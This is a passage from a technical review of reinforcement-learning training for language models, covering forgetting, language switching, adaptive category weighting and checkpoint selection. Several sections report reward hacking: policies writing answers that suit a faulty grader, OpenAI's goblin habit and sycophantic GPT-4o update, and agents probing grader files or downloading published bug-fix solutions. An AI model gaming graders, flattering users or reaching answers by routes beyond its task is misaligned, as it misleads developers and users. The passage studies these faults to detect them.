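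Liu and colleagues also give a simple explanation of why a plateau can hide forgetting. Suppose that in each epoch a policy learns a fraction $g$ of the tasks it can't yet solve and loses a fraction $d$ of those it can. The share it can solve, $m$, stops changing when gains equal losses:

$$g(1-m) = d\,m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{g}{g+d}$$

If the policy learns 10% of unsolved tasks per epoch and forgets 2% of solved ones, the share of tasks it solves levels off at 83%, even though it can learn every task. Reducing the rate of forgetting would raise that ceiling, whereas adding data would not. Tracking individual tasks across checkpoints distinguishes this plateau from one in which the policy keeps failing the same tasks.

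### Reasoning that switches to English

In other cases accuracy keeps rising and only the language of the answers goes wrong. The switch to English at Gnani.AI affected questions outside the training mixture, but a model can also switch on questions in the language it is being trained on. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained three small models with GRPO on school maths problems translated into five languages, with a reward for correctness alone. The team measured the share of words in each answer written in the target language's script.

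| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Target-language words before | Target-language words after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 8.3% |

Llama's accuracy rose by about the same amount in Ukrainian and Thai, but it stopped using Ukrainian and mostly kept using Thai. Accuracy curves for each language would not have shown this difference. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, so collapse was not inevitable in either language.

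In the Ukrainian run, the switch happened between about steps 100 and 250, as accuracy rose sharply. According to the paper, some rollouts happen to be in English, and these are right more often. GRPO therefore gives them positive advantages, which makes English more likely in the next batch. Harder problems widen the gap between the two languages. After 2,000 steps on school maths in Korean, Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean on the school maths test. With harder problems added to the training data, the share fell to 14.5%.

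A reward for staying in Ukrainian prevented the model from switching languages but reduced the gain in accuracy. Sampling rollouts at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 1.0 also kept Ukrainian at 81.2% of words, with an accuracy of 65.6%. Lower temperature makes rollouts less varied, so in this case less exploration preserved the behaviour the team wanted. A check based on writing system takes little enough compute to run on every rollout, but it can't distinguish French from English.

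Controlling the language a model reasons in does not rule out other regressions. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on generated reasoning problems in 11 languages, with a bonus for reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompt. In the languages used for training, 90.7% of rollouts were in English with the English bonus, and 94.9% were in the prompt's language with the prompt-language bonus. Reasoning in English was on average 1.3 to 4.1 points more accurate than reasoning in the prompt's language, depending on the model.

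Some of the trained models still became much worse at particular tasks. With the English bonus, Qwen3-4B gained an average of 1.0 point on easy maths in its training language but lost 15.7 points on hard maths. Qwen3 models trained on Swahili or Telugu became severely worse at unseen tasks with English content, although they maintained their performance in the training language. Splitting the results by language alone or by difficulty alone would make these losses harder to see. Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not tune the training settings for each model, so some of the regressions may be avoidable.

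### Overfitting and mixed training

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its models, compares a model trained on a mixture of chat, instruction following, maths and code with separate copies trained on only chat, only instruction following or only maths. Each single-category copy earned a higher training reward in its category than the mixed model did, but the mixed model's results on outside benchmarks were similar or better.

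Training only on precise instructions improved scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions, but scores on AlpacaEval, which tests chat answers, fell. Training on a mixture of data produced a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high. The report suggests that mixing data limits overfitting and the exploitation of faulty rewards.

Both results have simpler explanations. If batches are the same size, a mixed run includes fewer prompts from each category per step, so its training reward in each category should rise more slowly. The mixture also included chat prompts scored by a judge model, so the mixed run trained directly for something close to AlpacaEval. Plotting reward against the number of prompts used from each category would remove the difference in exposure. Comparing rewards on training and held-out prompts under the same grader would then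 show whether the single-category copies had overfitted.

In other experiments, mixtures gave conflicting results on held-out tests. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), training reward rose in single-category runs on maths, code and knowledge questions, but a model trained on a mixture of all three was 2.7 points more accurate overall. *RM-OPD* (2026) found that models that judge other models' answers did consistently worse after mixed training with GRPO than after training on each category alone. A lower training reward in a mixture is therefore weak evidence of better generalization, which has to be checked on held-out tests in each case.

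### Answers that suit the grader

A held-out set doesn't help if it uses the same faulty grader. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model learned to write answers to legal questions that looked more professional and were less often right. The first checkpoints already showed the two measures moving apart:

| Step | Training reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
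| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong over the whole run and only four went from wrong to right, so chance cannot explain the fall in accuracy. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal phrases.

The odd wording can be as simple as an apology. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy's answers contained more and more apologies until training collapsed. Reading a few top-scoring answers would have exposed the fault. Length alone is a weaker sign, since the answers in *Olmo 3* first became slightly shorter and then longer while reward rose across all categories.

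Early agreement between the reward and an independent score doesn't guarantee later agreement. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a checklist as the reward and tested it with separate criteria. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31.2%. The independent score then declined and was below its peak at step 600, while the training score climbed to 72%.

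*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why this common rise and fall in the independent score is not a reliable test for a faulty reward. A grader that adds the same amount to every score still ranks all answers correctly, so optimizing against it causes no decline. Other faults do harm from the beginning, so the independent score has no peak. The harm depends on whether the grader's errors favour answers that the policy can learn to produce.

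### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a misdirected reward that directly affected only one system prompt but changed answers elsewhere. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

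The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found that "goblin" appeared mostly in responses to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of the word, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

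The prompt could have caused some of this, since it asked for playful language, so OpenAI examined the rewards by comparing training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task controlled for the fact that some tasks, such as fantasy stories, give a model good reason to mention goblins.

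This explained the habit under the Nerdy prompt, but not why it also appeared without that prompt. OpenAI then tracked the mention rate over training with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, although the reward applied only when the prompt was used.

Splitting the results by system prompt first located the likely source of the habit and then showed that the habit had spread, and a combined count would have hidden both findings. Suppose the rate quadrupled in both conditions, from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. In an equal mixture of the two, the second increase would account for about 1% of the total change and would be easy to miss. Plotting each rate relative to its own starting value shows that both quadrupled.

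OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to other answers. The curves support this, but another reward applied in both conditions could also have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would be a stronger test.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

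OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured words such as "goblin" and "gremlin", and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent.

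### Auditing many environments

OpenAI began with a word that people had noticed. A team with more than a hundred sources of reward needs to search for faults that nobody has reported. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe such a search at General Reasoning, a company that trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents. The training used 147 environments, each with its own tasks and grader. Every one to three days, the team audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. It looked for:

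- impossible records, such as a session with two final results
- sessions lost to software failures
- actions that suggested an agent was looking for the answer or the grader's files
- large clusters of sessions with the same score
- faults in the three best sessions of each environment

The audits led to 305 fixes in 114 environments. The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was feedback or error messages that revealed part of the reference answer.

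In one programming environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the same score. A program that gave the same response to every test could earn that score, which was 75% of the best honest result. The mean reward would have looked like moderate progress, but a histogram of rewards shows a spike at that score.

Fixing one fault sometimes led the agents to exploit another. After the team removed published solutions from a set of bug-fixing tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded them from the internet. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, and accounted for about 87% of the reward in that sample.

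A grader that crashes and returns zero can also misdirect training, because GRPO then treats a possibly correct answer as wrong. If the crashes depend on the answer, they bias the policy as well as adding noise. For example, a grader that times out on long answers trains the policy to write short ones. Zarov and colleagues recommend testing each environment with empty, constant and always-failing answers, all of which should score about zero. Running known correct solutions as well would catch false zeros.

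The number of fixes shows how common these faults are but not how much they harm the final model. Liu and colleagues measured that harm for bug fixing. They found 5,351 tasks, out of 17,861, where a plausible but wrong repair could pass the tests. They strengthened the tests for most of these, then trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests.

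| | Original tests | Stronger tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks retired as solved by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.5% (best score up to step 350) | 59.1% (step 200) |

The model trained with the stronger tests appeared to learn fewer tasks but did better on new ones. Both models trained on the same tasks, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Some of the apparent progress under the original tests must have come from wrong repairs that passed those tests.

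### A fault that no test measured

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

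OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy, so splitting their scores by subject, language or system prompt would probably not have revealed the problem. The goblins were easier to trace because anyone who suspected the word could count it in saved answers. Measuring sycophancy requires a purpose-built test, such as asking the same question twice, with the user favouring the right answer the first time and a wrong one the second.

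The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and released the update. It has since begun adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the measured results look good.

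## Changing how often each category is trained

When a category falls behind and its grader works, developers can raise its mixture weight so that the model trains on it more often. Developers who use fixed weights have to choose them before the run, without knowing how each category will respond. Several teams therefore let software adjust the weights during training.

A rule for changing how often each category is trained needs a goal, such as favouring the weakest category, the one improving fastest, or the one that helps the others most. These can be three different categories. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this when training Qwen3-1.7B on maths, code, logic, simulation, tables and science. With categories sampled at random, the model's lowest average test score was in logic, at about 13%. In a run with the paper's method, science had the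 largest advantages early on, which many methods treat as a sign of fast learning. The gradients from table questions agreed best with those from the other categories, which suggests that training on tables helped the others most.

The goals can also lead to opposite decisions about the same category. If a category's reward is stuck at 0.2, a rule that favours weak categories gives it more training, while a rule that favours progress gives it less.

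### Extra samples for a lagging category

*UI-Mate* (2026) gives a category extra samples when its reward is below the average by more than a set gap. Suppose three categories earn rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the gap is 0.1. The average is 0.47, so only the third category qualifies. The gap prevents small random differences from changing the mixture.

A rule that compares categories with each other can miss a decline in a strong one. In the earlier hypothetical run, the refusal score fell from 0.90 to 0.70 but was still the highest, so refusals would not have qualified for extra training. Comparing each category's score with its own earlier score would detect the drop. It would also avoid treating a category as weak only because its problems are harder.

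### Favouring categories that are still learning

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, treat the choice of category as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each category is a machine, and its payout $r_t(c)$ is the average absolute advantage of its rollouts at step $t$. The method, SEC, keeps a running score for each category and samples categories according to those scores:

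$$Q_{t+1}(c) = \alpha\, r_t(c) + (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(c) \qquad\qquad p(c) = \frac{e^{Q_t(c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{Q_t(c_j)/\tau}}$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how quickly old results lose weight, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the scores affect sampling. For categories with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the sampling shares are 44%, 32% and 24% at a temperature of 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 0.3.

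With right-or-wrong rewards, advantages are largest when the policy succeeds about half the time. SEC therefore tends to start with easier problems and move to harder ones as the policy improves. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B trained on three puzzles at three levels of difficulty, making nine categories. This table gives accuracy on a harder level that was not in the training data:

| Puzzle | Random sampling | SEC |
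| --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| Zebra (logic grids) | 25.4% | 31.2% |
| ARC (abstract patterns) | 25.1% | 32.7% |

The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect a collapse in Countdown accuracy midway through the random run. When trained on one puzzle at a time, the 3-billion-parameter model gained between 6 and 7 points on the harder level of each puzzle. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points on Zebra but lost 1.1 on Countdown and 1.8 on ARC.

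Other teams got mixed results with SEC. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (*PAC*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths, code and knights-and-knaves puzzles. With SEC, the model scored 85.1% on the puzzles, compared with 64.0% with random sampling, but its MATH500 score was 53.5%, compared with 72.7%. A large advantage means that an update could be large, but that update may not raise the reward. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness when they sampled tasks by gradient size.

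The method that Yu and colleagues propose, also called PAC, adds a measure of recent progress. For each category, it fits a line through the average rewards of the last 16 steps. It then divides each slope by the sum of the absolute slopes of all categories, and combines the result with the average absolute advantage:

$$u_i = \left(1 + s_i^{\text{prog}}\right) s_i^{\text{adv}}$$

Suppose three categories have average absolute advantages of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and progress scores of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. Their utilities are 0.64, 0.72 and 0.64. The third category has the largest advantages, but its falling reward lowers its utility to match the first category's.

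PAC samples the categories equally for 50 steps, then switches to Thompson sampling. It stores an estimate of each category's utility and the uncertainty in that estimate. To fill each place in the batch, it draws a random value from every category's distribution and takes a prompt from the category with the highest draw. After every update it adds some uncertainty, so a rarely sampled category can still be chosen.

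Over three seeds, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PAC averaged 51.7% across maths, code and logic, compared with 43.5% for random sampling and 47.2% for SEC. Nearly all of the lead over random sampling came from the logic puzzles, where accuracy rose from 64.0% to 88.8%. The maths average fell slightly, and code rose by 0.1 points. PAC's lead was smaller with a 32-billion-parameter model (60.0% against 55.6%), but more than half of it came from maths.

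It is less clear that the progress term caused the improvement. Yu and colleagues argue that it moved training away from the puzzles once their reward levelled off. Their own figures suggest that the advantages did most of this:

| | Steps 51–100 | Steps 151–200 | Steps 251–300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles' share of sampling | 58% | 59% | 26% |
| Absolute advantage, puzzles | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
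| Absolute advantage, maths | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Progress score, puzzles | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Progress score, maths | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

By steps 251–300, the puzzles' advantages were about half those of maths, so a rule based on advantages alone would also have cut their share. Earlier, in steps 151–200, the progress term favoured the puzzles, raising their utility to 0.39, just above the 0.37 for maths. The paper's test without the progress term doesn't show what that term contributes either, because its scores are identical to SEC's on all five benchmarks, although the two methods should use different samplers.

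### Favouring categories that help the others

The method in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Transfer-Aware Curriculum (TAC), estimates transfer from the gradients that training already produces. It trains on one category at a time and works as follows:

1. After each step, TAC takes the gradient for the last four layers, compresses it to 4,096 numbers and scales it to unit length.
2. It adds this direction to a running average for the category.
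3. Every two steps, it computes the cosine between each category's average direction and those of the others, and takes the mean.
4. It smooths these means and rescales them so that the category with the best alignment scores near 1 and the one with the worst scores near 0.

The score for choosing a category is then

$$S_m = \beta\,\hat L_m + (1-\beta)\,T_m$$

where $\hat L_m$ is the average absolute advantage, standardized against recent values, and $T_m$ is the transfer score. With $\beta = 0.2$, transfer has four times the weight of the advantage term. At $\beta = 1$, the method becomes a version of SEC.

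Yang and colleagues gave each category 1,000 training questions and averaged results over three seeds:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Maths first, then the others | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| SEC | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| TAC | 33.9 | 31.3 |

On Qwen, SEC drew about half of its batches from science by step 60. TAC favoured science only briefly, then moved towards tables. A separate experiment supports that move, since training on tables alone improved simulation by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for maths alone. TAC gave maths and code less training than random sampling did, yet their benchmark scores mostly rose. Yang and colleagues attribute this to general skills learned from the other categories.

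The cosine is a crude measure of transfer, since Ding and colleagues found serious interference between categories with a cosine near zero. TAC's rescaling can also exaggerate small differences, because a spread of only 0.01 in the smoothed cosines is enough to make the transfer scores cover the full range from 0 to 1. TAC's benchmark gains are better evidence that it works than its ranking of categories is.

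### Protecting the worst category

Ramesh and colleagues' method, Multi-Task GRPO, is based on group-robust optimization. This older approach trains a model to do well on its worst group of examples instead of on the average example. It alternates between updating the model and raising the weights of groups with high loss. Researchers had already used it for image and text classifiers and for choosing mixtures of pretraining data.

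The usual version fails with GRPO because the loss cannot be used to rank categories. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so if every answer counts equally and there is no KL penalty, the objective before an update is zero whether the policy solves 10% of a category or 90%. Multi-Task GRPO uses the average reward $J_k$ instead.

In principle, the method maximizes the average reward while limiting the gap between any two categories to $\varepsilon$. Ramesh and colleagues replace this strict limit with a penalty:

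$$\max_\theta \min_z \sum_k z_k J_k(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_k \left|z_k - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Here $z_k$ is the weight of category $k$, and the weights add up to 1. The minimum over $z$ shifts weight towards low rewards, while the penalty pulls the weights back towards equality. Moving weight from one category to another is worthwhile only if their rewards differ by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, only the gap between the first and third is large enough, so all of the first category's weight moves to the third, giving weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

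The strictest case is $\varepsilon = 0$, where only the worst category counts. The software moves towards this solution gradually. It stores an unrestricted number $\xi_k$ for each category and converts these numbers into weights with the softmax function. After each training step, it updates them with step size $\eta$:

$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \eta\, z_k\Big(J_k - \sum_j z_j J_j\Big) \qquad\qquad z_k = \frac{e^{\xi_k}}{\sum_j e^{\xi_j}}$$

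A category below the weighted average gains weight, and one above it loses weight. Starting from equal weights and a step size of 5, one update gives:

| | Category A | Category B | Category C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Reward minus weighted average | +0.333 | −0.067 | −0.267 |
| Change in $\xi$ | −0.556 | +0.111 | +0.444 |
| New weight | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

If the rewards stay the same, the weights after five updates are 0.03, 0.11 and 0.85, and after ten they are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The weighted average falls towards C's reward, so eventually even B is well above average and loses weight. A smaller step size only delays this. When the team tried the strict rule, nearly all the weight went to the current worst category until another became worse. Countdown received almost no training after the early steps.

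To prevent this, Multi-Task GRPO replaces $J_k$ in the update with

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$$

where $I_k$ is the change in the category's GRPO objective after the latest policy update. The objective's level says nothing useful about performance, but its change shows whether the update made the better rollouts more likely. A weak category that is improving quickly therefore needs less extra weight than one that has stalled.

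Suppose category C improves by 0.10 and the others do not improve. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the signals for A, B and C are 0.16, 0.08 and 0.14, so B now has the lowest signal. One update from equal weights gives weights of 0.31, 0.36 and 0.33. With $\lambda = 1.2$, the signals are 0.96, 0.48 and 0.34, so C has the lowest again. Larger values of $\lambda$ bring the method closer to the strict rule.

For small steps, the improvement term approximates how well a category's gradient agrees with the combined update. Multi-Task GRPO lowers the weight of a category with strong agreement because that category is already benefiting, whereas TAC raises it because training on that category should benefit the others.

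Ramesh and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, a penalty that pulls all the $\xi_k$ towards zero. On three puzzles, the stronger penalty gave a similar worst-category score to the improvement term and a higher average. On nine categories, the stronger penalty had a lower worst-category score than DAPO, while a moderate penalty beat DAPO but did not match the improvement term at high $\lambda$. The improvement term seems worth its extra complexity mainly in larger mixtures.

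### Keeping the intended shares

New weights have little effect if zero-gradient filtering removes most prompts from the category that they favour. The sampler in Multi-Task GRPO therefore sets its quotas for the prompts that remain after filtering:

1. It draws a target number of usable prompts for each category, according to the weights.
2. It estimates each category's zero-gradient rate $\rho_k$ from earlier steps and multiplies the category's weight by $1/(1-\rho_k)$, up to a maximum of 5.
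3. It generates rollouts for three times as many prompts as the batch needs and discards the zero-gradient ones.
4. It draws more prompts for any category still below its target, for at most ten rounds in the three-puzzle experiment and two in the nine-category one.
5. It keeps up to the target number from each category and fills any remaining places from the surplus.

The weights in the example are 0.18, 0.34 and 0.48. If the zero-gradient rates are 50%, 20% and 80%, the multipliers are 2, 1.25 and 5, so the sampler should take about 11%, 13% and 75% of its prompts from the three categories. After filtering, the usable prompts have the intended shares, but three quarters of the generation work goes to the third category.

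### Results of the three experiments

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on medium versions of Countdown, Zebra and ARC. The second used easy, medium and hard versions of each. The third trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, ARC and science questions. This table gives accuracy in the worst category, with Multi-Task GRPO at its best tested setting:

| Training data | GRPO | DAPO | Multi-Task GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
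| Three puzzles | 30.3% | 52.6% | 58.8% ($\lambda = 0.25$) |
| Nine puzzle categories | about 30% | about 40% | 46.3% ($\lambda = 1.2$) |
| MATH, ARC and science | 15.0% | 25.0% | 37.6% ($\lambda = 0.2$) |

DAPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO because it also filters zero-gradient prompts. In the first experiment, it accounts for 22 of the 28 points that separate Multi-Task GRPO from GRPO. The remaining lead of about 6 points is modest for categories with 200 test problems each, and the paper does not report the spread between repeated runs. The 12.6-point lead in the third experiment is stronger evidence.

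Two partial versions show how the first result depends on the sampler:

| Method | Worst category | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the sampler and equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

Adaptive weights without the sampler raised the worst score by 11.6 points but lowered the average by 8.1. The sampler with equal weights scored higher than DAPO on both measures, so developers who don't want adaptive weights may still benefit from enforcing their intended mixture.

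Multi-Task GRPO took about 10% longer per step than DAPO in this experiment because it had to generate more rollouts. It still reached 50% accuracy in its worst category after 38.6 hours, while DAPO took 98.0 hours.

In the nine-category experiment, favouring the weakest category more strongly, by raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.2, increased accuracy in the worst category but lowered average accuracy. At high values of $\lambda$, the gains were concentrated on hard Zebra puzzles. A team using this method has to decide how much average accuracy to give up, and the experiment does not identify a value of $\lambda$ that is right in general.

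The team also trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. Multi-Task GRPO reached 45.8% in its worst subject, higher than any baseline's worst-subject score. Several baselines peaked and then declined, while Multi-Task GRPO did not. The reported scores don't reflect this decline because they come from the checkpoint where each method did best in its worst subject.

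### Weights on rubric criteria

*POW3R* (2026) adaptively weights the criteria in a rubric, a checklist for grading answers. This lets training shift its emphasis between qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of between groups of prompts.

Changing these rubric weights has a more direct effect than changing a category's share of the batch, because it can reverse which of two answers GRPO reinforces. Suppose one answer is accurate but unclear and another is clear but inaccurate. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity, the accurate answer scores 0.7 and the clear one 0.3. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, so do the scores, and GRPO reinforces the inaccurate answer instead. Changing a category's share cannot cause this reversal, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. Developers may therefore want a minimum weight on essential criteria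 such as accuracy.

### When a category is weak for the wrong reason

A low reward can come from a faulty grader or from problems that the model cannot solve. More training would then waste computation or reinforce bad answers. The rules respond differently to such faults:

| Fault | Rule that favours weak categories | SEC | PAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grader rejects every answer | More training | Less training | Less training |
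| The grader gives 0 or 1 at random | Depends on the other categories' rewards | More training | More training |
| The policy exploits the grader and its reward rises | Less training | More training while rollout scores vary | More training |

The improvement term in Multi-Task GRPO does not distinguish a category of impossible problems from one that has stalled and needs more training, because both have low reward and no improvement. The sampler can redraw only a limited number of times, and other categories fill the missing places in the batch. This may limit the harm to the policy update, but the system still uses computation on useless rollouts.

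PAC gives such problems little weight because their advantages are zero, but it can also neglect hard problems that the policy could learn with more attempts. ARC had such learnable problems in the third Multi-Task GRPO experiment. It was the weakest category under DAPO, but its accuracy rose from 25.0% to 37.6% with the new method.

None of the experiments used a deliberately faulty grader. Ramesh and colleagues consider their weighting reliable with verifiable rewards and leave other rewards to future work, but even verifiable rewards can be wrong. Developers should check a category's grader and problems before raising its weight. Capping each category's weight would limit the damage from faults the checks miss.

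### Judging a run with changing weights

Adaptive weights also make the overall training reward harder to interpret, because they change the mixture of categories. In the worked example, one weight update lowers the weighted average from 0.47 to 0.37, even if the policy stays the same.

Recomputing the average with fixed weights removes this effect. Held-out problems also allow a fair comparison between methods, and all four teams used them for their main results. However, the software still uses noisy training rewards to choose the next weights. With PAC, the number of recent steps in its calculations made a large difference to accuracy on the hardest puzzles:

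| Steps in the window | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 23.8% |
| 16 | 30.2% |
| 32 | 29.6% |
| 64 | 27.1% |
| 128 | 24.4% |
| 256 | 24.0% |

Random sampling scored 25.5% in the same setting, so PAC with a poorly chosen window did worse than using no adaptive rule. A short window makes PAC react to noise, while a long one includes results from a policy that has since changed. The best length will probably depend on how many prompts each category has per batch and how quickly the policy learns.

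The gains from adaptive weights also vary between studies. PAC and TAC beat random sampling by 2 to 8 points on average, with three seeds each. *DataFlex-RL* found no clear gain from three other adaptive methods. These results don't contradict each other, because the methods and training data differ. But they do show that gains aren't guaranteed, so any new rule needs to be compared against a fixed mixture with enforced shares.

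## Choosing checkpoints, ordering stages and restoring lost skills

Whatever mixture a team uses, it ends up with many saved checkpoints and has to pick one to ship. Suppose that three checkpoints from a hypothetical run show these changes from the starting model, in percentage points:

| Checkpoint | Maths | Code | Refusals | Average with weights 60/30/10 | Average with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
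| Step 200 | +6 | +4 | 0 | +4.8 | +3.3 |
| Step 400 | +10 | +6 | −3 | +7.5 | +4.3 |
| Step 600 | +13 | +5 | −9 | +8.4 | +3.0 |

Step 600 scores highest under the 60/30/10 weights, and step 400 scores highest under equal weights. Only step 200 satisfies a rule that no category may fall by more than 2 points. The choice between them depends on how much each category matters, which more precise scores would not settle. The training mixture is a poor guide to a category's importance, since its share often reflects how much data the team had or how slowly the model learned it.

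A team using only weights would rarely choose step 200. If maths keeps twice the weight of code, step 400 ranks above step 600 only when refusals get more than 22% of the total weight, and step 200 ranks first only when they get more than 53%. A team that will not accept a serious fall in refusals should therefore set a minimum for refusals instead of searching for weights that produce the same choice.

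### Testing a floor

A measured change is only an estimate, so the floor should apply to its confidence interval. Suppose that the probe set has 400 refusal prompts and both models answer each one once. If $b$ answers turn wrong and $c$ turn right, the standard error of the change is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

| Checkpoint | Turned wrong | Turned right | Change | 95% interval |
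| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 200 | 6 | 6 | 0.0 | −1.7 to +1.7 |
| Step 400 | 20 | 8 | −3.0 | −5.6 to −0.4 |
| Step 600 | 42 | 6 | −9.0 | −12.3 to −5.7 |

With a floor of −2, step 200 passes because its whole interval lies above the floor, and step 600 fails because its whole interval lies below it. Step 400 is undecided because its interval contains the floor. For a category like refusals, an undecided result should count as a failure, because otherwise a team could get more checkpoints approved by testing fewer prompts.

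The strict rule requires a large probe set. If 3% of answers flip by chance, a checkpoint with no real change passes only 64% of the time with 400 prompts, and 90% with about 790. With floors on 20 independent categories, an unchanged model has a 90% chance of passing them all only if each category has about 1,500 prompts. The rule does not need a Bonferroni correction, because a model that is below the floor in one category still has to pass that category's test.

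The team responsible for failures in a category should set its floor, such as a safety team for refusals. A training team has an interest in the overall gain, and if it sets the floor after seeing the scores, it can choose one that its preferred checkpoint meets. Whoever sets the floor also needs the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release, but the company gave more weight to favourable user results and released it.

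A floor set relative to the previous release allows a slow decline, since five releases that each lose 2 points lose 10 in total. Adding a fixed minimum score prevents this. The acceptable drop also depends on the starting score, since a fall from 90% to 88% increases the number of wrong answers by a fifth.

### Repeated selection on one probe set

A team that always picks the highest-scoring checkpoint is partly selecting for luck. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Testing many checkpoints against a floor causes the same problem. A checkpoint whose true change is exactly −2 has a 2.5% chance of passing, but with 20 such checkpoints and independent errors, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

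Checkpoints from one run have correlated errors, so the effect within a run is usually smaller. But teams often use the same probe set for many runs and keep the rewards, mixtures and learning rates that scored well on it. Over time, the recipe can overfit to those prompts even if the model never trains on them. To detect this, teams can keep a second set of prompts, use it only to test checkpoints they have already chosen, and replace it after a few releases.

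### Why the best scores do not add up to a model

In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept selection and final testing separate in this way. They asked AI agents to choose training data for maths, code, finance, medicine and science over five rounds. The agents saw scores on one set of tests after each round, and the team scored the models on other tests after the run. Training used supervised fine-tuning, so the results are evidence about choosing checkpoints but not about reinforcement learning.

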